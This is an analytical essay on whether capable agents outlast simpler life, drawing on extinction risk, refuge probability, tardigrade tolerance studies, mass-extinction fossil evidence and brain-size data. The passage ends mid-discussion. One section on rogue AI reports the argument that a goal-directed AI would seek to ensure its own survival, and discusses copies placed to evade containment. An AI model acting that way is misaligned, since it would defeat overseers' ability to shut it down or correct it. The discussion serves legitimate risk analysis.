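# Whether More Capable Agents Are Harder to Destroy Than Simpler Life

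## The question and the two opposing arguments

A tardigrade, an animal usually less than a millimetre long, can dry out almost completely and revive when water returns. While dry, it can endure cold and radiation that would kill a person. A person is far less tough, but can hear a flood warning and drive to higher ground. People who study extinction, and more recently those who study the risks of artificial intelligence, disagree about which of these abilities does more to protect against destruction. Some hold that capable agents are hard to destroy because they foresee threats and work out how to respond. Others reply that bacteria and horseshoe crabs have been around far longer than any intelligent animal, and that intelligence has drawbacks.

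*Capability* means how wide a range of problems an agent can solve, including ones new to it. *Simpler life* means organisms that survive without general problem-solving: microbes, tardigrades, and most invertebrates. *Destroy* is harder to define, and much of the disagreement comes from using it imprecisely.

### What "harder to destroy" leaves open

The claim has no answer until somebody fixes what has to survive, what threatens it, and for how long.

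Whether more capable agents are harder to destroy depends on whether the thing that has to survive is an individual, a population (the members of a species living in one area), a whole species, or a lineage (a group of related species with a common ancestor). David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, told the podcaster Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that without technology he would die within hours in Oxford in December. The city's population, however, survives every winter. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) similarly argues in *The Precipice* that one human alone in the wilderness is not exceptional, but that a group is remarkable because it pools what its members know and hands it down.

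*Persistence* is how long a population, species or wider lineage lasts before it dies out, and comparing figures across these levels can mislead. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, compares the 450 million years of horseshoe crabs with the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, but the first figure is for a lineage and the second is for a single species. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, according to Ord, and *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million. Humans are young by comparison, so their record so far settles very little.

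Threats also differ in whether an agent directs them. An *untargeted threat*, such as an asteroid, follows no plan, while a *targeted threat* has an agent behind it who searches for survivors and adjusts to their defences. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord puts the chance of extinction over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. He reasons that natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and favours killing the host only so far as it helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or an apocalyptic cult may be trying to kill as many people as possible. This reasoning is more reliable than the numbers, which are his own judgement; other researchers put the engineered risk far lower. An engineered virus is also only partly a targeted threat, because its designer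 aims it, but after its release no agent pursues the survivors unless the designer is still at work.

The speed of a threat also matters. Deutsch (2005) remarked in a TEDGlobal talk that if a star exploded a few light years away, everyone would be dead. The Sun's brightening will also make the Earth uninhabitable for animals, but over billions of years, which leaves plenty of time to adapt or leave.

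An agent's chance of survival depends on the length of time considered. A 1% risk of extinction per century is small over one century, but *Homo sapiens* has lived through roughly 2,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord uses this calculation to argue that the natural risk to humans must have been much lower than 1% per century. It also means that an agent can be quite safe over a human lifetime but almost certain to die out over geological time, even if its risk per century never rises.

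### Three ways to survive

*Endurance* is surviving a shock through bodily toughness, without responding to it. The tardigrade survives this way, and so does *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that withstands radiation, drying and vacuum that would destroy almost any other cell. Endurance requires no warning or time to react, but it works only if the body is already resistant to that kind of shock.

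*Adaptation by selection* occurs when a population changes because variants that happen to resist a threat outlive the rest. Suppose a drought kills 99 plants in every 100, and the survivors are mostly those with deep roots. The next generation will have deeper roots, though no plant learned anything. Selection can solve problems that nobody understands, but it requires generations, survivors, and resistant variants that exist before the threat arrives. In an essay on the website of IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that because no disaster has ever ended the human species, people have evolved no biological or cultural mechanisms for managing one that could.

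*Adaptation by foresight* is change that happens because an agent predicts or understands a threat and acts on it. Examples include evacuating before a flood, or working out how a new disease spreads and imposing a quarantine. Deutsch thinks selection and foresight are more alike than they look. He told Harris that the pattern of base pairs in a gene is knowledge, just as a scientific theory is, because both contain something true and useful about the world. But selection produces knowledge through deaths, while an agent with foresight can drop a bad idea and live. Nobody can learn from a failure that ends everything, which is why Ord insists that threats to the whole human future call for foresight rather than trial and error.

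### The adaptability argument

The case for capable agents has four premises:

1. Capable agents foresee some threats and act before they strike.
2. When a threat is new, capable agents can invent a response to it.
3. Capable agents spread to more kinds of places, so fewer threats reach all of them.
4. After heavy losses, capable survivors can rebuild.

So, the argument concludes, capable agents are harder to destroy than simpler life.

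This argument is most naturally associated with Ord and Deutsch, though neither sets it out in this form or compares people with tardigrades. The premise about spreading is Ord's. With boats, clothing and fire, early humans travelled further than any mammal before them and settled in a wider range of environments. A *Summary of The Precipice* on the Effective Altruism Forum concludes that probably only a mass-extinction event truly threatens such a species, and there have been five of those since complex life began. In *Extinction of the human species*, the Cambridge researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) adds that a catastrophe would have to remove virtually everyone across all those environments, leaving any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond would also have to fall short.

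The premise about invention is central to Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He holds that anything the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. It follows that people's survival depends on creating the relevant knowledge in time, far more than on resources or a friendly environment.

Deutsch and Ord disagree about what to do with this ability. Deutsch argues that no precaution can avert an unforeseen problem, so the capacity to fix problems matters more than avoiding them. He compares this to medicine, where doctors treat a punched nose without teaching the patient to dodge. The comparison is fair for minor injuries, but repair requires someone to do it, and there might be no one left after the disasters that concern Ord.

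The argument is weak because all four premises describe what agents can do, while the conclusion is about outcomes. Asteroids show how large this gap may be. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, a kind of foresight no other species has had. Yet Wiblin and colleagues list among the facts they took from Ord's book that no deflection method devised so far would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. Deutsch thinks humanity is guaranteed to be able to survive, but he concedes that nothing guarantees it will.

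### The fragility argument

The case against capable agents also has four premises:

1. Capability costs resources that an organism could have spent on something else.
2. It slows reproduction, so losses take longer to make good.
3. It creates *dependence*, which is reliance on outside things, such as power, supply chains or other agents, without which an agent stops working.
4. It produces new dangers, some of them large enough to destroy the agents who made them.

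So capable agents may persist for less time than simpler life, even if they are better at getting out of any particular scrape.

Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, gives the fullest version of this argument. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Mammals with larger brains also tend to have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. A trait can therefore help each animal that has it and still leave the species worse off, so the question needs separate answers for the individual and the species. These premises about energy and reproduction describe animals, however. A computer program needs electricity and hardware, but it has no gestation period and copying it can take seconds.

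Dependence and self-made danger do not rely on biology in this way. Deutsch's December in Oxford is the simplest example of dependence, though he takes it as good news. Once people know how to build a water supply, water arrives without anyone thinking about it, but if the supply fails, everyone loses water at once. Dependence also affects how much reassurance to take from the past, because foragers did not rely on a power grid. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. He also reports the reply of Seth Baum, another researcher on catastrophic risk, that the estimate leaves out how those old threats would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

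The supposed champions of capability agree with its critics about self-made dangers. Ord says that since the first atomic bomb, humanity has posed a greater threat to itself than nature has. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he puts existential risk this century, in which he includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, at about one in six, while the natural part can hardly be much more than one in 10,000. Both figures could be badly off and the imbalance would remain. Klotz goes further and treats self-endangerment as a structural consequence of general intelligence that any such species would face. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a single species that has not yet died out. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in a book chapter, *Technological Wild Cards*, that progress also supplies remedies, and Ord thinks people can still choose to reduce the risk.

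The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The adaptability argument is mostly about coping with a given shock, and the fragility argument is mostly about lasting through a long stretch of time. A species could be good at the first and bad at the second. The arguments do conflict over whether spreading out protects a species. According to the adaptability argument, every new settlement adds protection, while according to the fragility argument, that depends on what the settlements share.

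### Refuges and shared weaknesses

A *refuge* is a place or state in which part of a population escapes a threat that kills the rest. An island can be one, and so can a bunker or a dormant spore. Suppose a population has *n* refuges, and each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all of them fail is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all fail) = *p*ⁿ

Enough refuges can give good protection even when each one is likely to fail. If a severe threat has *p* = 0.9, each refuge has only a 10% chance of surviving. Ten such refuges all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, so it is more likely than not that somebody survives. Fifty all fail with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005.

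The result is sensitive to *p*. If the threat becomes slightly more effective, so that each refuge fails with probability 0.99, the chance of losing all fifty rises from 0.5% to about 61%.

It is more sensitive still to the word "independently". A *common-cause failure* is the loss of several seemingly separate refuges or systems through one shared weakness. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, have a homely case. A traveller with money for a taxi seems safe if the bus breaks down, but bus and taxi both rely on the traffic, and a jam stops both. To put this into the formula, let *c* be the probability that a shared weakness takes out every refuge together, and let *p* apply only when it does not:

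P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the results are:

| Refuges | All fail, no shared weakness | All fail, 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.100 |

The right-hand column never falls below 0.1, however many refuges there are, and going from 50 to 100 barely lowers it. In the extreme case, where the refuges either all survive or are all destroyed, fifty give no more protection than one, and the probability returns to 0.9.

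Hawking's case for settling other worlds rests on this kind of reasoning. Peter Forbes, in a review that The Marginalian (2011) quotes, reports that Deutsch endorses it in *The Beginning of Infinity* because an asteroid will come one day, and even nuclear weapons may not be able to stop it. A disaster that affects the whole planet would threaten every refuge on Earth.

A targeted threat creates its own common causes of failure. Someone hunting for survivors may find a map to other hiding places in the first one, or learn what hiding places look like, so *p* rises with each success. Microbes occupy a huge number of refuges without planning, and those refuges have no links for a hunter to trace. Capable agents can choose refuges deliberately and keep them apart, but they also tend to trade, talk and share equipment, which can link the refuges.

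### What turns on this for AI

A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts against the will of those responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop. Levinstein and Rushing expect that an advanced AI with goals would probably try to ensure that it, or a successor with the same goals, survives, since nothing would advance those goals if no agent were left to pursue them. They are much less sure that it would try to take control of the resources people need, and they note that its reliance on electricity and the internet could make a takeover harder.

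If the adaptability argument carries over to such a system, shutting down one copy achieves little. The system may have foreseen the attempt and placed copies elsewhere, and *containment*, stopping a harmful agent from spreading or acting further, would have to reach every one of them. If the fragility argument carries over, the copies share a supplier, a network or a type of chip, and people could stop them all by cutting off what they share. Which argument applies also affects how long the harm continues, since a system that needs constant outside support may last days, while a self-sufficient one could last decades. Even a short-lived system could do damage that outlasts it, so *reversal*, restoring what a catastrophe destroyed or took away, is a separate task.

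## Planet-wide disasters, from tardigrades to dinosaurs

The case for simpler life is strongest in a planet-wide disaster. There may be no time to think and nowhere to run, so a body that can endure the conditions has an advantage. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) considered the most extreme version of such a disaster, asking what kind of astronomical event would completely sterilise an Earth-like planet. They treated the tardigrade as the hardiest creature on Earth, so an event counted only if it killed every tardigrade.

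### Boiling the oceans

Most of the ways a cosmic disaster could kill people would leave something alive in the sea. A nearby stellar explosion might destroy the ozone layer and expose the land to deadly radiation, but water would shield many marine species. Sloan and colleagues expect life around volcanic vents on the ocean floor to carry on even if dust from an asteroid blocked the sunlight. Gamma rays intense enough to kill a tardigrade on the sea bed would boil the water above it first, unless the sea were only a few metres deep. The remaining threat is heat, so the question is how much energy it takes to boil the oceans.

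The energy is the mass of the oceans, multiplied by the heat capacity of water, multiplied by the rise in temperature:

E = *M* × *C* × *T*

The oceans hold about 1.35 × 10²¹ kg of water, and each kilogram needs 4,184 joules to warm by 1 °C, so warming all of it by one degree takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules. Sloan and colleagues assume that tardigrades would survive until the oceans had warmed by 100 degrees, which takes 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules. They also assume that all the energy goes into the water and spreads evenly. In a real disaster, most of the energy would go elsewhere, so this assumption overstates each threat.

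An asteroid hits the Earth with kinetic energy ½*M*(*v*∞² + *v*ₑ²), where *M* is its mass, *v*∞ is its speed before the Earth's gravity pulls it in and *v*ₑ is the Earth's escape velocity, 11.2 km per second. To supply 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, it needs a mass above about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg. At the density the paper uses for a typical asteroid, it would be nearly 120 km across. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 km across, and by the same arithmetic its energy would have warmed the oceans by less than a tenth of a degree. Astronomers know of only 19 asteroids above the mass threshold, plus a few dwarf planets.

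A supernova spreads its energy in all directions, so Earth receives only a tiny fraction, which shrinks with the square of the distance. The explosion would have to be within 0.04 parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years) to boil the oceans. The nearest star system is 1.3 parsecs away. A supernova there would warm the oceans by about 0.1 °C, and none of its stars is large enough to become one. The nearest star that could is about 45 parsecs away.

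A gamma-ray burst is more dangerous because it concentrates a similar amount of energy into narrow jets. For a jet angle of 2°, the paper gives a lethal distance of about 13.8 parsecs, which looks too large. With the stated energy and angle, a burst would boil the oceans only out to somewhere between 2.5 and 5 parsecs, depending on whether 2° is the full width of the jet or half of it. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the paper puts the chance of a burst within even 13.8 parsecs that points at the Earth at about 3 in 10 billion per billion years.

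More seriously, the paper's own estimates don't support its headline figure. Sloan and colleagues conclude that the probability of complete sterilisation is below 10⁻⁷ per billion years, but in the same discussion they put the rate of deadly asteroid impacts at up to about 10⁻⁵ per billion years. Impacts are only one part of the total risk, so if their rate could be that high, we can't know that the total is below 10⁻⁷. The weaker bound is safer to use, though even that relies on extrapolating the impact rate to asteroids far larger than any in the measured range.

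The paper also considers a chain reaction in which an impact evaporates part of the ocean, the water vapour traps heat, and the warming evaporates the rest. This would lower the energy threshold by about a factor of 100. Sloan and colleagues do not model this chain reaction, but they still expect it to be very rare.

### How much heat a tardigrade can take

The calculation depends on a tardigrade surviving in water close to boiling point, and experiments show that it can't. Neves, Hvidepil and colleagues (2020), in *Thermotolerance experiments on active and desiccated states of Ramazzottius varieornatus*, heated groups of about 20 animals from a species that often lives in roof gutters, then counted how many were moving two days later. Among active animals, 24 hours at 37.1 °C killed half, and at 40 °C they all died. A few hours of acclimation raised the temperature that killed half to 37.6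 °C, a statistically significant increase but still far below boiling point.

Dried tardigrades tolerated far more heat. Half survived an hour at 82.7 °C, but when the exposure lasted 24 hours, the temperature at which half survived fell to 63.1 °C. At 70 °C, 94% survived one hour and none survived a day. Reports of tardigrades enduring 150 °C involve exposures of minutes.

In *An evaluation of thermal tolerance in six tardigrade species*, Loeffelholz, Meese and colleagues (2024) found results much like those for roof-gutter tardigrades. The species that was hardiest when active tolerated 41 °C after a 45-minute warm-up. It coped well with 45 minutes at 38 °C, but none survived 24 hours at that temperature. They suspect that heat tolerance in dried tardigrades is a by-product of the ability to survive drying. One of the six species survived no heating once dry.

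*Antioxidant Defense in the Toughest Animals on the Earth* (Sadowska-Bartosz and Bartosz, 2024), a broader review, gives figures for other kinds of shock. Radiation doses are in grays, where one gray is one joule absorbed per kilogram of body.

| Shock | Active tardigrades | Dried tardigrades | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat for 24 hours | Half die at 37.1 °C | Half die at 63.1 °C | Neves and colleagues |
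| Heat for an hour or less | Hardiest species tolerates 41 °C | Half die at 82.7 °C | Loeffelholz and colleagues; Neves and colleagues |
| Storage at −22 °C | 24–45% survive 587 days | 15–51% survive 3,040 days | Sadowska-Bartosz and Bartosz |
| X-rays or gamma rays | Half die at roughly 3,000–6,000 grays | About the same | Sadowska-Bartosz and Bartosz |

A tardigrade in the sea cannot dry out, so the column for active animals applies to a heating ocean. Neves and colleagues cite earlier work on a marine species in which half the animals died at 29 °C and all died at 36 °C. The deep sea is only a few degrees above freezing, so about 35 degrees of warming would probably be enough, rather than 100. This cuts the energy needed to about a third. The minimum size of a deadly asteroid falls to about 80 km across, and the maximum deadly distance for a supernova rises to about 0.07 parsecs, though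 there is still no star that close.

The conclusion that life is hard to eradicate therefore still holds, but it should not have been based on the tardigrade. Neves and colleagues distinguish animals that tolerate extreme conditions for a while from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) that grow best in them. Some archaea grow in water above 100 °C around deep-sea vents, which makes them better candidates than any animal for the last survivor of a boiling ocean.

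Individual toughness is also a poor guide to whether a population will persist. A radiation dose of 5 grays would kill about half of the people exposed to it within a month, while a tardigrade can survive hundreds of times more. But doses above about 1,000 grays leave tardigrades sterile, and one species stopped reproducing after only 500. Eggs early in their development are far more vulnerable, and in one species a dose of about 48 grays kills half of them. A pond full of irradiated adults might therefore survive for a few months and then die out because they left no offspring.

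Dormancy lets an animal survive a period that would otherwise kill it, but this protection also has limits. According to Sadowska-Bartosz and Bartosz, dried tardigrades can last about a decade, and the longest well-documented revival is of animals frozen for 30.5 years. That could be long enough to outlast the cold and dark after an impact, but not thousands of years of hostile conditions.

### Who survived the end of the Cretaceous

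No disaster since animals evolved has come close to boiling the oceans, so the fossil record shows only how they fared in milder ones. The best-studied of these came at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck what is now Mexico. About three-quarters of species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds.

Klotz treats this and other mass extinctions as natural experiments on whether intelligence helps species survive catastrophes. If it did, he argues, more intelligent species should have survived more often, but he finds no sign of this. The survivors at the end of the Cretaceous tended to be small, to eat a varied diet, and to live in burrows or water. The surviving mammals were mostly small, nocturnal insect-eaters, and he credits their survival to their size and shelter. He finds a similar pattern in the even worse extinction at the end of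 the Permian period, 252 million years ago, which killed about 81% of marine species.

Much of this is right, but the absence of brains from the list of survival factors is weaker evidence than Klotz suggests. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) reviews the traits that researchers have compared between victims and survivors, including geographic range, body size, abundance, diet, breathing and circulation, and shell composition. Brain size isn't among them. Much of the evidence comes from shellfish and other marine animals, and brains leave a record only where a skull has preserved their shape. An effect of brain size could easily be missing from the literature because hardly anyone has looked for one.

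The evidence on individual traits is also more mixed than Klotz's summary, which says that species with higher metabolic demands and more complex nervous systems fared worst across the major extinctions. Larger fish, lizards and snakes did worse at the end of the Cretaceous, but size made no difference for clams and snails. At the end of the Permian, the marine animals that suffered most had heavy shells and *less* complex breathing and circulatory systems. A complex circulatory system doesn't imply a complex brain, but the Permian result is hard to reconcile with any rule that simpler bodies do better.

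The adaptability argument counts spreading to many places as a protection. Klotz, drawing on the palaeontologist David Jablonski, calls geographic range the most pervasive factor in survival, at least for groups of related species. Payne and colleagues agree that widespread groups survive better in normal times, but find that the advantage shrinks greatly in mass extinctions. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, a study of molluscs, found the same weakening, although groups with narrow ranges still died out more often. It suggests this is because a global disturbance stresses every region more evenly. Having people on every continent is excellent protection against a regional drought, but it should help less against a planet-wide common-cause failure, such as dust filling the sky everywhere.

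#### Mammal brains after the impact

Klotz also argues that mammals' brains grew after the disaster, as they spread into the habitats the dinosaurs had left empty, and that intelligence therefore helped them exploit the recovery rather than survive the crisis. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, tested when the growth happened. They scanned 34 fossils, half from the ten million years after the impact and half from the Eocene, which followed, and compared their relative brain size with that of earlier mammals. Relative brain size is the size of the brain compared with what the animal's body mass and ancestry would predict.

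Relative brain size fell after the impact because bodies grew faster than brains. Several groups separately developed much larger brains for their size only in the Eocene, which began 56 million years ago, and most of that growth was in regions that handle the senses. An earlier analysis, which Klotz relies on, found increases after the extinction but did not directly include fossils from the first ten million years after it. The newer evidence changes Klotz's timing but strengthens his point, since even the recovery began without relatively larger brains.

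In the University of Edinburgh's press release, *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022), the team went further and said that large brains would probably have been detrimental in the chaos after the impact, because they take a lot of energy to maintain. This is plausible, but the fossils don't show it. Testing it would require comparing mammals that died at the boundary with those that lived through it, and the study mostly compares successive periods. Even if the half of the mammals with relatively larger brains had survived, relative brain size could still have fallen afterwards if their descendants evolved heavier bodies.

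The mammal groups that dominated the early recovery had smaller brains. They dwindled during the Eocene and eventually died out, while larger-brained groups such as early horses, whales and primates flourished. Bertrand and colleagues link this to growing competition in crowded ecosystems. If they are right, larger brains may have helped mammals much more in the long run than in the emergency, which is nearly the opposite of what the fragility argument predicts.

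#### Bird brains across it

Birds are the most awkward case for Klotz, because they are the only dinosaurs that survived and they have unusually large brains for reptiles. The case depends on whether their brains were already large at the time of the extinction. In *Bird neurocranial and body mass evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, Torres, Norell and Clarke (2021) examined a nearly complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed bird from about 70 million years ago that was closely related to the surviving group, and used scans to reconstruct part of its brain's outline.

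*Ichthyornis* lacked the enlarged cerebrum and low-set visual lobes that all modern birds share. Its brain was shaped more like that of *Archaeopteryx*, which lived some 80 million years earlier. So the modern bird brain seems to have appeared near the origin of the group that survived, and the relatives that died out apparently lacked it. Torres and colleagues suggest that differences in the senses, perhaps especially vision, may help explain why modern birds survived.

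They also tested the rival explanation that the survivors were just smaller, and found no support for it. Their estimates for the ancestor of modern birds ranged from 2.4 kg to 10.9 kg, depending on which fossils they included, so any single figure is uncertain. But whichever fossils they used, most early branches of modern birds came out larger than most other birds living at the end of the Cretaceous.

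The argument that brains helped birds survive works by elimination. A trait that the victims shared with the survivors can't by itself explain who survived, and Torres and colleagues use this reasoning to dismiss the flexible palate, which *Ichthyornis* seems to have had in some form. The brain passes this test, but so does any other trait that modern birds inherited from their common ancestor and their extinct relatives lacked. The test also depends on one crushed skull. Another fossil, the 93-million-year-old *Cerebavis*, also had an enlarged cerebrum and low-set visual lobes, but nobody is sure where it belongs in the bird family tree. If it falls outside the surviving group, at least one bird with a modern-looking brain left no descendants. Better eyesight is also different from the general problem-solving that the adaptability argument is about.

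A recent review, *Whence the birds*, still lists the brain and inner ear of modern birds among the features that may partly account for their survival. On a fair reading of the end-Cretaceous record, brains did not obviously help mammals but may have helped birds. Even a clear result would be of limited use here, because none of the animals being compared could foresee the asteroid impact.

### Comparing like with like

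Klotz's second line of evidence is how long some groups of organisms without general intelligence have survived. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have existed for 2.7 to 3.5 billion years, sharks for over 400 million, and crocodilians for about 250 million.

These are ages of whole lineages, as is his figure for horseshoe crabs, which have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. A fair comparison uses species on both sides. Ord's figure for mammal species is about a million years, and common estimates for marine invertebrate species are about 5 to 10 million, or five to ten times as long. The difference still favours simpler life, but it is much smaller, and brains may not explain it because mammals differ from clams in many other ways.

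Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If mammal species die out at a constant rate and last a million years on average, about 74% of them (*e*⁻⁰·³) reach that age. Human survival so far is therefore no evidence for or against the idea that intelligence protects a species.

The comparison could instead use lineages on both sides, but then the answer depends on where each lineage starts. Humans are primates, a group tens of millions of years old. They are also mammals, whose brains Bertrand and colleagues trace back more than 200 million years, and vertebrates, which are older than horseshoe crabs. Cyanobacteria are a very broad group, so the proper counterpart would be a group as broad as all vertebrates. Klotz also cites sulphur bacteria that have looked the same for 2.3 billion years, but bacteria have a limited range of shapes, so an unchanged shape doesn't show that a single species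 lasted that long.

Another problem with the list is that horseshoe crabs and sharks are on it because they survived. Trilobites, which also lacked general intelligence, died out after more than 250 million years. Klotz counts the nautiloids among the great survivors, at about 500 million years, but mentions elsewhere in his paper that their shelled relatives, the ammonites, died out with the dinosaurs. Neither group had anything like human intelligence, so its absence can't explain why only the nautiloids survived.

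A proper test would take every lineage alive at some early date, score each one for intelligence without knowing its fate, and count how many at each level of intelligence survive. General intelligence cannot be tested this way, because on Klotz's definition only one living species clearly has it, and that species is too young to appear on a list of the oldest lineages, however robust it is.

Klotz grants much of this. He says that the long-lived lineages show only that life can last a long time without general intelligence, and that it is premature to draw conclusions from the human record. Both claims are right. His stronger suggestion, that intelligence may be a net liability for survival, needs other evidence, such as the dangers that intelligent species create for themselves.

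### What foresight adds

Klotz grants that a sufficiently advanced intelligence might do better than the species in the fossil record, since no species before humans could have predicted an asteroid, let alone stopped one. He considers this objection to his reading of the fossils fair but speculative, because no such intelligence has faced the relevant conditions.

Deflecting an asteroid is now somewhat less speculative. NASA tested the idea in September 2022 by crashing its DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken just under 12 hours, by about 33 minutes. Some of the push came from the spacecraft itself, and more from the recoil as debris flew off the surface.

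The asteroid's speed changed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, so the method depends on acting early. A similar change along an asteroid's path around the Sun would shift its position by very roughly 2,500 km over a decade. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so this could turn some hits into misses, and two decades of warning would be much better than one.

The same spacecraft would be almost useless against an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. A body 10 km across has about 250,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same push would change its speed by only 1/250,000 as much and move it about 100 metres over a century. DART is therefore good evidence that people can prevent some impacts, including ones that could destroy a city, but they still cannot deflect asteroids large enough to cause human extinction.

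A species that deflects an asteroid also protects every other species on the planet, including tardigrades. The foresight to do this would make humans harder to destroy than they were before, but not harder to destroy than tardigrades, which would get the same protection without any foresight.

The Sun grows brighter by very roughly 10% every billion years. As it warms the Earth, rock weathers faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants can no longer grow. Eventually the oceans boil away. Most estimates of the time left for complex life are between about one and two billion years. The lower estimates come from models in which oxygen runs low after about a billion years, and the higher ones from models in which carbon dioxide falls more slowly, so plants last longer. Microbes deep underground may survive longer still.

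If cyanobacteria are about three billion years old, more than half of their time on Earth has probably passed. Sloan and colleagues point out that a planet's star will eventually sterilise it, even if nothing else does. Cyanobacteria cannot wait out the heat, because it will be permanent, and selection cannot adapt them to life without a sea, though it can adapt them to a warmer one. Only an agent that can leave the planet or counteract the heat could survive beyond this limit.

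This is a point in favour of capability only if capable agents survive long enough to use it. A species with the typical mammal's risk of extinction would have no realistic chance of lasting a billion years. To have even odds, it would need an annual risk below about 1 in 1.4 billion. Humans could settle elsewhere in the next few centuries instead of waiting that long, if that turns out to be possible, but they would have to survive until then.

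The only conceivable way for simpler life to leave a planet without help is to ride on a rock that an impact has thrown into space. Traspas and Burchell (2021), in *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts*, tested the landing by freezing tardigrades and firing them from a gas gun into sand. All of them survived at 0.73 km per second, but none did at 0.90, and faster shots left only fragments. Each shot carried only two or three animals, but landings on other planets usually involve speeds well above 1 km per second. Microbes are tougher. In earlier experiments, between one in 10,000 and one in a million survived shock pressures about 40 times higher than the tardigrades could take. They would still have to survive the journey, and the Martian rocks that have reached Earth took so long to arrive that radiation would have killed any known organism, even at the centre of the rock.

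## Brain size and extinction in mammals and birds

Hunting, farming and a changing climate are a better test of whether brains help mammals and birds survive than the asteroid at the end of the Cretaceous, which no animal could have prepared for. An animal can sometimes respond to these more recent threats. Biologists can also measure brains in hundreds of species, including some that recently went extinct and others now in danger.

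The *cognitive buffer hypothesis* holds that larger brains help animals cope with new conditions by letting them change their behaviour quickly instead of waiting for their bodies to evolve. The biologist Eric Abelson gives an example in Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. If the climate turns colder, an animal that can't grow thicker fur might build a warmer nest or spend more time in the sun. This is a modest version of the adaptability argument, since the animal only has to respond to the cold, not foresee it.

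The rival hypothesis, which is also a premise of the fragility argument, is that large brains slow reproduction and therefore recovery. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, cite an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains had 19% fewer offspring than guppies bred for small ones.

Both hypotheses could be true. What matters then is which effect is larger, and that may depend on the threat.

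### What brain size measures

Most studies of brains and extinction use relative brain size, which adjusts for body size because larger animals have larger brains. The Barbary macaque and the siamang, a kind of gibbon, both weigh about 11 kg and have the same diet, but the siamang has a larger brain (123 g compared with 95 g) and lives at a lower density (about 14 animals per square kilometre compared with 36). The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* gives these figures as an example of a wider pattern in which mammals with larger relative brain sizes tend to live at lower densities. The pattern is strongest in primates and meat-eaters.

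Relative brain size is an imperfect measure of capability. In primates, performance on cognitive tests correlates better with absolute brain size, or with the ratio of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) to the rest of the brain, than with relative brain size, according to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a similar result for self-control in mammals and birds.

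A large brain may also help with only some problems. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports tests on 203 birds from 15 species. The larger-brained species were better at extracting food that was hard to reach, and observers had recorded them inventing more feeding techniques in the wild. But they were no better at self-control, or at learning when the experimenters changed which cue led to food.

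It is also difficult to estimate how large a brain an animal of a given size should have. Researchers usually plot brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that a curve fits 1,504 mammal species better, because brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in heavier animals. A straight line therefore overestimates the expected brain mass of the heaviest mammals, which makes them look small-brained. The raw measurements are uncertain too. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size*, compared figures for more than 1,000 bird species and found that they varied substantially between datasets.

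### The mammals that outlived the Ice Age

Many of the world's largest land animals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Biologists still disagree about how much hunting and climate change each contributed. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, tested whether brain size helps explain which mammals survived. They compared 50 species that died out in this period with 291 living ones, using skull cavity volume as a measure of brain size. They left out mammals lighter than 1.4 kg and species from small islands.

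Living species had brains 83% larger, on average, than extinct species of similar weight. The difference fell to 53% when the comparison accounted for taxonomic order (a broad group such as carnivores or primates) and to 14% when it accounted for the whole family tree.

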